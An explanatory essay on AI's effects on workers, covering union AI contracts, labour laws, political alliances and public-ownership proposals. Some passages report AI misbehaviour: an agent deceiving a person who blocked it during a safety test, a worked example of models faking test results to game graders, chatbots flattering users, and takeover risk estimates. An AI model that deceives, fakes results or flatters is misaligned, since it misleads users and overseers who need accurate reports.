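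VFRAME suggests that owners' interests enter AI more through the choice of data and goals than through the mathematics. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to take AI over, but a group of friends can't retrain a large language model from scratch. Workers who seized a data centre would inherit a model that a company had trained for its own customers, and changing it would take specialists and a lot of money. According to The Ideas Letter's *Automate the C-Suite*, Marxists have reached a stalemate between those who plan what to do with technology after the revolution and those who experiment with using it to bring one about. VFRAME is a modest success for the second group, though on a much smaller scale than either group has in mind.

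### Systems that don't do what their owners want

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the American armed forces. In such a takeover, a union president or a workers' council would be just as powerless.

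Christiano's worry starts with how companies train AI. He helped to develop a method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same event, said that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". Christiano described a safety test in which a person stood in an AI agent's way and the agent resorted to deception instead of stopping.

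A grading scheme can produce dishonesty that nobody wanted. Suppose a company trains AI to write programs and grades it by the percentage of tests the programs pass. Honest work scores 80. A faked result scores 100 if the grader misses the fake and zero if the grader catches it. If the grader misses more than 80 per cent of fakes, cheating earns a higher average score than honest work, and training will tend to make cheating more common, whether the company is owned by investors or is a workers' cooperative.

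Faking a test result is much less serious than taking over a country, but Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He puts the risk for next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government would exist within a year if there were no slowdown. If only AI that powerful could take over, the two one-year figures imply a roughly 30 per cent chance that it would do so if it existed, though Christiano may have based them on different assumptions. He also thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping such AI under control.

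These are an expert's guesses, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. The evidence that training can reward the wrong behaviour is stronger than the evidence for any particular date or probability.

### Changing the owner, then the system

Two hypothetical changes can help to decide whether a harm comes from who owns an AI system or from the system itself. In the first, the same system gets a different owner, such as a cooperative or a government. In the second, the owner stays the same and the system changes. If only the new owner would remove the harm, the ownership thesis explains it best. If only the new system would remove it, the system itself is the cause.

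| Harm | Same system, new owner | Same owner, new system |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace surveillance | Could end, if the new owner doesn't want to watch people | Little help, because the owner can buy another system |
| Layoffs | Workers could share the saved time, if competition allows | Little help, if the new system saves as much work |
| Flattering chatbots | Flattery continues until the new owner retrains the model | Less flattery, though the owner may lose some users |
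| Cheating on tasks | Cheating continues | Better training and checking could reduce it |
| Loss of human control | Danger continues if the new owner keeps running the system | Danger falls, if anyone can build a system that people can control |

Surveillance depends mostly on who is in charge. A cooperative could vote to switch off software that monitors its members' messages. But an employer doesn't need a profit motive to watch people. At the government-owned US Postal Service, handheld scanners let supervisors see when a carrier has stopped moving.

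Public agencies also hold a lot of information they have never had time to read. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie says the US Treasury's financial crime unit receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them. At ten cents a report, AI could read them all for $400,000. Changing the AI system would protect workers less than changing the owner's aims, because if one model refused to identify union supporters, an employer could look for another that would.

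Layoffs also depend on the owner, within limits set by competition. If the ten accountants own their firm and take a shorter week on full pay, their costs stay the same, while a rival that dismisses one accountant in ten can lower its prices. To match those prices, the cooperative may have to cut pay by up to a tenth, as much as it cut hours. Many people would prefer that to a one-in-ten chance of losing their job, but socialists promise shorter hours without a pay cut. Owners without shareholders also dismiss people, as the American government did in 2025.

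Chatbots' flattery is harder to attribute to either ownership or the systems themselves, because both the training method and the profit motive encourage it. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. People who compared answers sometimes preferred a well-written flattering one to a correct one. A charity's chatbot trained on the same preferences would also flatter people. But a company that makes money from subscriptions or advertising has an extra reason to tolerate flattery, since it may bring users back.

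In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT within days after users complained that it praised almost everything they said. The company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Going back to an earlier version made the chatbot less flattering without any change of owner. But it took public embarrassment for OpenAI to do this, and the company might have kept selling a version whose flattery was harder to notice.

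Cheating on tasks fits the systems thesis much better. Present owners usually want to stop it, because customers don't want to pay for faked work. They may still sell a model that cheats if customers can't tell, or if rival models cheat just as often, so a different owner might spend more on preventing it. But the new owner would still have to solve the same technical problem.

If AI escaped human control, changing its legal owner would make no difference. Before that point, ownership could matter a great deal, because a cautious owner could refuse to build or run the system. The two-way test leaves this out because it starts with a finished system, which biases it in favour of the systems thesis. Owners decide what to build, how long to test it and when to release it, much as Noble thought managers and their sponsors had chosen which machine tool to develop. A company's haste could cause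 a model to cheat, even if the model would keep cheating after the company was gone.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from exploitation?

People who study AI's present harms and people who fear a catastrophe have distrusted each other for years. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) say a perceived conflict between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" affects how much people working on AI can trust each other and collaborate. The conflict became more visible after March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors replied that the letter ignored the harm companies were already doing, including the exploitation of workers.

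The letter did mention work, asking whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and it said "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. Three years later, in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used both passages to support a bill to halt data centre construction, evidently seeing no need to choose between the two worries.

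Critics make the distraction charge in two ways. Aradau and Bunz argue that books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) deterred people from acting in the present by directing their attention to a future catastrophe. Meanwhile, companies built narrower kinds of AI into everyday life almost undisturbed. Workers Vanguard blames the companies themselves. It says executives warn that AI could kill people because they want to convince the public that their businesses are "too dangerous to fail" and that only experts like themselves should control the technology. As evidence, it notes that some of them called for both a slowdown and tighter export restrictions on Chinese companies.

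Survey experiments suggest that the public can worry about AI's existential risks without losing sight of its immediate harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported the experiments, which involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, in 2025. Reading about existential risks made people more concerned about them, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Politicians and donors may be easier to distract, because they have limited time and money. In their midterm fights, for example, the two AI networks argued about safety rules rather than jobs.

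The claim that warnings serve the companies may be true of some executives, but it fits Hinton and Christiano badly. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, yet he says AI companies should stop working on better algorithms "right now", which would badly hurt their business. Some critics are also inconsistent, treating Dario Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs as a confession but dismissing executives' warnings about losing control as advertising. Either kind of warning could be sincere, self-serving or both, and looking at what the systems do is a better way to judge it.

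The opposite complaint is that people who hold the class view underestimate what the machines can do. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Brian Merchant sees the disruption workers describe as a centuries-old power struggle, not a technological revolution. It could be both. Christopher Webb's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Jacobin, 2026) describes a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking him, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" When he gives Claude a problem that has stumped the team, it produces an impressive solution within minutes.

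The engineer still has his job, but he minds that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority and that he now feels replaceable. Class-war critics care about this sort of harm, and it happened because the software was good. A critic who assumed that AI was mostly hype would not have predicted it.

People who fear catastrophe also have doubts about an alliance. *Conflicted on AI Politics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it is generally good to automate tasks and free people for other work. The writer agrees with opponents of automation that AI should slow down, but is torn about how to respond to their reasons. The two groups could campaign together for a pause, but they would probably disagree once somebody built AI that was safe, obedient and able to do most people's jobs.

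### Profit as a reason to take risks

The journalist Garrison Lovely tries to join the two arguments in his book *Obsolete*. He calls people who share his position "reformers", and thinks that AI's present harms and its possible catastrophes have the same causes: competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. In his post *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, he divides the alignment problem into four layers. The first two are getting machines to do what people want, and wanting the right things. The third is economic, because companies will make AI safer only as far as that helps them compete. The fourth is geopolitical, because fear of foreign rivals makes governments unwilling to slow down.

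An owner doesn't have to be unusually reckless to take a terrible risk. Imagine a company that could earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests, with a 1 per cent risk of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The world's expected loss is $100 billion, or five times the company's gain. But the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, their expected loss is only $10 billion, so on average they still profit from the early release.

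In this example, a change of owner helps only if the new owner would suffer more of the loss. A cooperative of AI engineers would have about the same limited stake as the shareholders. A government would have more reason to count the harm to its own citizens, but it might ignore the harm to foreigners, or decide that losing a race with China would be worse. So profit can explain why companies take risks with AI, but abolishing profit wouldn't necessarily stop other owners from taking them.

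Profit could also make a dangerous system hard to turn off. Lovely argued in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI* that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. AI companies also have few employees relative to their value, which leaves fewer people who could refuse to build something, as Google's employees did in 2018. In the extract from *Obsolete* that Jacobin published, Lovely calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were worth between $140 million and $167 million per employee, compared with between $3.5 million and $30 million for the world's most valuable companies in recent decades.

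Lovely considered milder reforms but concluded that the only adequate response is to stop trying to build machines that can fully replace human labour. He was encouraged by the Nuclear Freeze movement, which he credits with changing Reagan's mind about arms control. That comparison makes stopping look somewhat easier than it is, because ordinary businesses use AI for routine work such as accounting and had no such use for nuclear missiles.

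Sanders and Greg Casar have drafted a bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

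When Sanders announced the bill, he said that AI was escaping its makers' control and that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The bill is closer to the view that the harms come from the systems themselves. It would forbid any person or organisation, including a workers' cooperative, to build superintelligence, and its summary has no specific measures on wages, layoffs or monitoring at work. But the ban would protect jobs indirectly, since an employer would need AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks to replace most office staff.

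The bill might cover more than its sponsors intend. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the capacity to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Many models already on sale can deceive people, but Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is excited about medical breakthroughs AI might bring. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto the bill.

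### When nobody needs people's work

People could also lose control of their future without a takeover or deceptive AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of the work, that need weakens. Each step may look sensible at the time. A company might let AI make a decision because it is faster than a manager, and a government might come to rely more on taxes from AI companies than on taxes on wages.

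A general strike, for example, stops all output in a country where people do all the work. If AI does nine-tenths of the work and can carry on alone, the same strike cuts output by only a tenth, however united the strikers are.

Kulveit and colleagues go beyond a class-war argument because they think owners could lose their influence too. A chief executive who insists on reviewing every decision may fall behind a rival who lets AI decide. Eventually, shareholders could own companies whose decisions they neither make nor understand. The two-way test doesn't offer an easy remedy, because new owners would face the same competition, and an AI that did exactly what its user asked could still make people less necessary.

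One objection is that people can keep their influence without working. Most pensioners have no employer to threaten, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that pensioners won their rights in societies that needed workers, and that those rights might not last if hardly anyone worked. Oil-rich countries are a rough comparison. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, perhaps in part because their governments needed less tax from their citizens. Norway has stayed democratic, but it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969. If AI has a similar effect, workers have good reason to secure their influence while employers still need them.

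## What have unions won, and where do they disagree?

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared and while the studios still needed them. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) stopped work, and they returned in September with some of the first rules on generative AI in any American union contract. Actors, dockworkers and casino staff have also won protections against AI or other automation. But unions disagree about whether to negotiate over AI or refuse it, and about which allies to accept.

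### What the screenwriters asked for and got

The 2023 Writers Guild of America (WGA) strike was mainly about pay and shrinking writing staffs. The guild also wanted to stop studios from using AI to write scripts, treating AI text as source material, or training AI on its members' work. According to the WGA's summary of the talks (2023), the studios rejected these demands and offered an annual meeting about technology instead. After 148 days, the studios made substantially larger concessions on AI.

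The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract lets studios use AI but removes one way to save money with it. Suppose a first draft pays $100,000 and a rewrite pays $40,000. Without the contract, a studio could have AI produce a bad screenplay for almost nothing and hire a writer to "rewrite" it. The studio would save $60,000, and the writer might have to share the credit. Under the contract, AI is not a writer and its output doesn't count as a script, so the studio has to treat her as the first writer and pay her $100,000.

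Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but a studio can't require them to. It must also tell a writer if any material it gives her came from AI. Without that rule, she might never find out that she was entitled to the higher fee.

The guild did not get the ban it wanted on training AI on writers' work. The contract only records that the guild may still argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

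The staffing clause doesn't mention AI, but it may protect writers better than the clauses that do. It requires a series of seven to twelve episodes to employ at least five writers, unless one person writes every episode. If two writers using AI could do the work of five, the studio would still have to hire five. Before the strike, the studios refused to make a counter-offer on staffing.

The guild estimated that the whole deal was worth $233 million a year. The studios had offered $86 million and the guild had asked for $429 million, so the strike moved the studios about 43 per cent of the way towards the guild's demand. Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the AI terms would be a model for other industries that create content.

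### Three years later

The screenwriter John August said in March 2026 that the protections "have held up" and that studios weren't trying to replace writers with AI, according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. As one of the guild's negotiators, August had a reason to praise its contract, but also a reason to complain, because he was about to ask the studios for more.

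Many writers had lost work by then. According to the WGA, television writing jobs fell by 42 per cent, from 3,138 in the 2022–23 season to 1,819 in 2023–24. The guild blames the decline of cable television, cuts by streaming services and the strike.

Its figures support this. The number of series fell by 37 per cent, which explains most of the lost jobs. There were 8.0 writing jobs per series, down from 8.7 the season before but about the same as in 2019–20, before ChatGPT existed. The most junior writers still held about a quarter of the jobs, so there was no sign of the collapse in junior hiring that economists have found in other exposed occupations. But these figures end in August 2024, when AI was much weaker.

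The contract could control how a studio used AI on a series, but it couldn't make the studio order a series, which limited what the guild could demand in 2026. *Hollywood's AI war cools off* reports that the guild's health fund had a deficit of about $200 million (Snow, 2026), and the guild made this its priority. August had said there had to be some payment when studios licensed scripts to train AI. The studios refused, and the guild dropped the demand.

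The Writers Guild of America (WGA) kept its 2023 protections and gained a right to information. According to the WGA's summary of the contract, a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a briefing by a law firm that represents employers, describes the rule as covering licences to third parties for AI that the public can buy. A studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would apparently not have to notify the guild.

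Copyright law may not fill the gap. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* describes the guild's support for news organisations that are suing AI companies. The guild also backed Thomson Reuters against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival search tool. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* in The Rio Times reports that an appeals court ruled in September 2026 that this was not fair use, but distinguished the tool from generative AI. Even a complete victory over the AI companies would mainly help the studios, because they own the copyright in most scripts. The studios could charge more for a licence, but writers would need a contract to get a share of the fee.

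The new contract also runs for four years instead of the usual three, so the writers normally can't strike over AI until May 2030. AI is improving so quickly that a clause suited to the AI of 2026 may be useless long before the contract expires.

### Actors and their digital doubles

Actors had a different problem from writers, because a studio could use AI to copy an actor's face and voice. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for 118 days in 2023 and won rules on consent and pay for these "digital replicas". Its 2026 agreement closes several gaps in those rules, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). For example, producers will now need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.

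The most important change for bargaining power may be that producers can't use an actor's replica during a strike if she could have refused the work herself. Without this rule, a studio could keep filming with copies of the people on its picket line. Because employers can do less without a deal, the rule helps actors even if they never strike. However, it doesn't cover wholly artificial actors.

The union calls these artificial actors "synthetics". The best known is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. People in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a "Tilly tax", which would require any producer who used a synthetic to pay an actor's wage into a fund. The studios found this unacceptable, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. They agreed instead to use a synthetic in a human role only if it brought "significant additional value", and to notify the union and bargain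 first.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks this uncertainty will itself deter producers. Whether it does depends on the damages. Suppose a producer saves $20,000 in an actor's pay by using a synthetic and has a one-in-four chance of losing at arbitration. If damages could not exceed the actor's lost pay, the average penalty would be $5,000, and the producer would still gain by breaking the promise. Damages would have to be at least $80,000 for the average penalty to match the saving. The contract allows an arbitrator to award more than the lost pay, but nobody knows yet how much more.

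Some socialists think both unions gave in. World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) describes the two contracts as a "coordinated betrayal" by union officials and calls for workers to form committees independent of them. Most members who voted evidently disagreed. About 90 per cent of voting writers approved their contract, according to the WGA, and more than 91 per cent of voting actors approved theirs (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). The actors' previous contract, won by striking, got 78 per cent on a turnout of 38 per cent, SAG-AFTRA (2023) reported. These votes can't show whether another strike would have won more, but it would have been harder to sustain than the last one with so many people in Hollywood short of work.

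### Dockworkers and casino staff

Outside entertainment, dockworkers have won some of the strictest limits on automation. In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years and, a few months later, an agreement that continues a ban on fully automated terminals. Employers can add semi-automated cranes but, according to press reports, must hire a worker for each one.

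The cranes don't use generative AI, but the rule shows what a powerful union can get. The dockworkers could insist on it because a few tens of thousands of them could hold up much of the country's trade. If the cranes could safely run with fewer people, the rule also raises costs for shippers and their customers.

In 2023 the Culinary Union, which represents Las Vegas hotel and casino workers, won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service when technology eliminates a worker's job. A cook with ten years' service would get $20,000. If a machine saved her employer $50,000 a year, the savings would cover that payment in less than five months. The money would make up for part of her loss, but it is unlikely to save her job.

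### The AFL-CIO's eight principles

Most workers can't close a port. In October 2025, the AFL-CIO published a programme for everyone else, the Workers First Initiative on AI. AFL-CIO's *Introduction* to it argues that harmful AI "is not inevitable" and that doing nothing is also a choice. It has eight principles:

1. Strengthen labour rights and collective bargaining.
2. Set limits on harmful uses of AI at work.
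3. Protect copyright and other intellectual property.
4. Build a training system around workers' needs.
5. Give workers a voice in AI research and development.
6. Require AI systems to be transparent and their users accountable.
7. Use government purchasing to set a good example.
8. Protect civil rights and democracy.

The details are more demanding than the headings. The federation wants human review of decisions that software makes about workers and a ban on AI surveillance that helps employers break unions, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush*. It also says retraining must not be a "low-quality band-aid". But none of the eight headings is as specific as one worker per crane, and only the first would give workers the power to enforce the rest.

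The federation polled people on this programme with David Binder Research and published the results in 2026. In AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, 94 per cent of respondents said workers should know if AI is monitoring them. Among those with jobs, 7 per cent said their employer had disclosed how or when it used AI to monitor them, and 70 per cent said their employer had not. The federation describes this as a ten-to-one gap between what workers expect and what employers tell them.

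The 94 per cent is believable, since few people would object to being told. The gap is harder to interpret, because an employer that doesn't monitor anyone with AI has nothing to disclose, and its staff could truthfully be among the 70 per cent. The poll shows that very few workers have heard anything from their employers, but not how many employers are hiding something.

The federation wants these rules, so it has an interest in finding support for them. Its press release is not entirely consistent, since it says that more than three in four workers back every protection in the survey, but also that three kinds of protection have more than 72 per cent support. Either figure is a large majority. Support among Democrats and Republicans differed by only 3 to 6 points, which should matter to legislators in both parties if voters care enough about the issue.

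### New laws and vetoes

Unions have had some success in the states and very little in Congress. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, complained at the National Press Club in April 2026 that "no one has the will" to legislate. She said unions would use bargaining and strikes in the meantime.

| Measure | What it does or would have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2602 (2024) | Voids vague contract terms on digital replicas if the performer had no lawyer or union | Became law |
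| Illinois HB 3773 (2024) | Bans discriminatory use of AI in employment and makes employers tell workers about it | Became law, in force since January 2026 |
| New York LOADinG Act (2024) | Limits state agencies' use of automated decisions and protects their staff from replacement | Became law |
| California AB 2286 (2024) | Would have required a person aboard heavy driverless trucks | Governor vetoed it |
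| California SB 7 (2025) | Would have required human review when software drives a dismissal or disciplinary decision | Governor vetoed it |
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act (2024) | Would have made AI developers list the copyrighted works they train on | Congress did not pass it |

Most of the successful laws deal with discrimination, disclosure or a particular group of workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the two California bills that would have restricted private employers more directly. He said the 2025 bill was too broad and would have burdened businesses that used harmless tools. Newsom is a Democrat in a state where unions are unusually strong, so his vetoes show that workers can't rely on either party to regulate employers.

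The unions also helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. The ban might have stopped states from enforcing some of the laws they had already passed.

### Negotiate or refuse?

Shuler wants unions to help design AI. She told Fortune that employers should "get workers in the lab", and the AFL-CIO has worked with Microsoft on training and policy since December 2023 (Brady, 2026, *Can unions power the AI economy?*). The argument for this approach is that workers know how their jobs get done, and a union that refuses to discuss a tool will have no say in how it works.

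Other unionists would rather keep some tools out. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed a California bill to require a person in every heavy driverless truck. Refusing a tool makes most sense when using it would help an employer replace the worker. Translators who let their agency record every correction they make, for example, can't take the recordings back if they later learn that the agency is training AI on them.

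A union can accept some uses of AI and oppose others. The Writers Guild of America's contract lets writers choose to use AI, but the guild tells members to refuse when a studio asks to have AI transcribe their pitch, a spoken proposal for a film or series. A transcript would give the studio a written version it hadn't paid for.

Rob Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank, objects to both approaches when they limit what AI can do. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the AFL-CIO's efforts would only slow wage and economic growth, and that unions should campaign for better help for displaced workers. Seth Harris, a labour adviser to President Biden, replied that it was reasonable to reduce the risks to workers even though AI's effects were uncertain. Atkinson has a good case against rules that require employers to pay people to watch machines unnecessarily, but a weak one against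 rules on disclosure or consent, which need not make anyone less productive.

Competition limits workers' ability to refuse AI, much as it limits an employer's ability to be generous. If only one translation agency's staff refuse AI, they will probably lose their jobs when its customers go to a cheaper rival. The dockworkers' contract covers container ports along two coasts. The WGA bargains with the major studios together, so no studio gains an advantage over another by forcing its writers to use AI. But viewers can still turn to YouTube, and producers can still film abroad.

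### Who gains from a data centre?

AI threatens some union members' jobs and gives other members years of work. Data centres need electricians, pipefitters and welders, and the building-trades unions generally want companies to keep building them. Nearby residents often object to the noise, the water use and the possible effect on their electricity bills.

If 1,500 people spend two years building a data centre that then employs 100, construction provides 3,000 years of work, as much as the permanent staff will do in 30 years. An electrician on the site moves on when the building is finished, so her union needs another project. The neighbours stay, though few of them will ever work there. Any office staff replaced by the AI it runs will probably live somewhere else, and may belong to a union that the electrician's local branch never deals with.

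Tucson, Arizona, had such a dispute in 2025 over a large data centre called Project Blue. Construction unions supported it for the jobs, while many residents feared for the city's water. The city council unanimously rejected it in August, but the developer kept working on a version outside the city limits. A local refusal may therefore only move a data centre, which weakens the argument that construction workers should give up the wages for everyone else's benefit.

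Unions could instead demand conditions, such as union labour on data centre sites, a separate power supply and a guarantee that other customers won't pay for it. These would settle the residents' complaint about bills and the electrician's about wages, but would do nothing for an accountant whose job the AI could take. None of the AFL-CIO's eight headings mentions data centres, perhaps because it would be hard to write one that all its members could accept.

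### Sharing a stage with Steve Bannon

On 15 September 2026, Shuler spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, an event to demand controls on AI. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined it. Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA and Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, also took part, as did the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy.

The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, organised the event. It wanted to persuade Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), and it had published 33 principles for AI that emphasised human control and holding companies accountable. The organisers said that starting from "our common humanity" would let people trust each other and solve problems together. They also had a practical reason to invite the right,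 because Republicans controlled Congress and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, was saying that companies should police AI safety themselves.

World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) saw the event as a gift to people it calls fascists. It argues that Sanders and the union leaders were making the far right respectable, and were diverting workers' anger away from a fight against the whole political establishment. On this view, a campaign for "humans" hides the conflict between workers and owners, some of whom were paying for it. The article points out that Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it some $665 million in 2021. It also notes that in 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation linked to a far-right Swedish website. (The institute says it withdrew the offer after looking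 into the foundation.)

The complaint about money is only partly fair. Musk is one of the billionaires Sanders regularly attacks, but Buterin, who gave far more, doesn't run an AI company. The complaint about class is stronger. Chip Roy may help the unions restrain AI companies, but in 2021 he opposed giving workers more power over their employers when he voted against the PRO Act. That bill would have made it easier to form unions, which the first of the AFL-CIO's principles requires.

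The case for the alliance is that it has worked before. Blackburn led the Senate effort to remove the ban on state AI laws, and Bannon also campaigned against the ban. Accepting their support on one bill doesn't prevent a union from opposing them on the next. The danger the World Socialist Web Site describes would become real if unions began to drop demands on wages or organising to keep these allies.

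The alliance also adds to the unions' quarrel over data centres. Amy Kremer, another speaker, runs a group called Humans First, which was holding a 35-stop "Data Center Revolt" bus tour. Shuler therefore appeared alongside the leader of a group campaigning against projects that many of her federation's members wanted to build.

### Where there is no union

Only about 10 per cent of American employees belonged to a union in 2025, according to the Labor Department. The rate was about a third in government but about 6 per cent in private companies. It was at most about 2 per cent in finance and in professional and technical services, where language models can do much of the work. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* credits the writers with setting a historic precedent. But Brookings also expected most workers disrupted by AI to lack the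 writers' ability to win such terms, according to an article from Queen Mary University of London.

Union membership is low, but almost 70 per cent of Americans support unions, according to a Gallup figure that Brady cites. Employers spend heavily on stopping unions from forming. New unions also take years to organise and then have to win a first contract, which Amazon's JFK8 workers still lacked four years after voting to unionise.

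The translator may not be able to bargain collectively at all. If she is a freelancer, an agreement with other translators on a minimum rate to charge the agency can count as illegal price-fixing under American antitrust law, which is supposed to protect customers from powerful companies.

Some other countries extend union contracts to workers who never joined a union. In France, only about a tenth of employees are union members, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees because the government can apply an agreement to a whole industry. This also prevents companies from undercutting rivals that accept the agreement. If unions could win a rule on AI, extending it to a whole industry would make it much easier to sustain.

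Even strong unions may do little for people who don't have a job yet. About two-thirds of Danish employees are union members, but firms there have also been employing fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. A union mostly answers to its present members, who may let the employer shrink the workforce by not replacing people who leave. Staffing minimums like the screenwriters' do help people looking for work, because the employer has to fill the post again.

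Most American workers will probably be covered by a law on AI before they are covered by a union contract. The Illinois law already applies to a bank clerk who has no union. Her employer must tell her if it uses AI to decide whether to promote or dismiss her, but she has no right to negotiate over the decision.

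## Would public or worker ownership remove the harm?

A right to know about her employer's AI doesn't give the bank clerk a share of what it earns. Some critics would rather make people like her part-owners. On 18 June 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, that would give the public half of every large AI company. (A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned pool of investments.) If the harm comes from who owns AI, this change should remove much of it.

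### How the bill would work

The bill would impose a tax that companies pay in new shares instead of cash. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots or very large AI models. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

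The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control by holding special shares with extra votes. Anthropic's founders would drop from 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions to about 25 per cent. The Treasury could block an ordinary shareholder vote with its half, but would need other shareholders' support to win one. A company that later issued more shares, for example to pay staff, would have to give the fund an equal number, although Sanders calls the transfer a one-time tax.

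A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982. Splitting up several of the world's largest companies in 90 days is unrealistic, but Congress could easily extend the deadline.

A seven-member commission would cast the public's votes and choose its directors. The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the directors it chose could pursue them at the expense of other shareholders. One commissioner would have to represent "labor interests", but the president, rather than unions, would choose that person from a list drawn up by the Senate majority leader.

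Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders had no official cosponsors when he released the bill, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders could introduce it again under a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it.

### About $1,000 each

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion "at current valuations", which implies that the companies were worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic were each expecting to be worth about $1 trillion, so most of the fund would have to come from chip makers such as Nvidia and the AI businesses of other large companies.

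The bill allows the government to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. A more cautious 4 per cent would provide $280 billion, or about $820 each. But Congress would have to approve the money every year, and could spend it on health care or housing instead of cheques. Alaska's oil fund, one of Sanders's models, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 but only $1,000 in 2025, partly because the state's politicians decide the amount.

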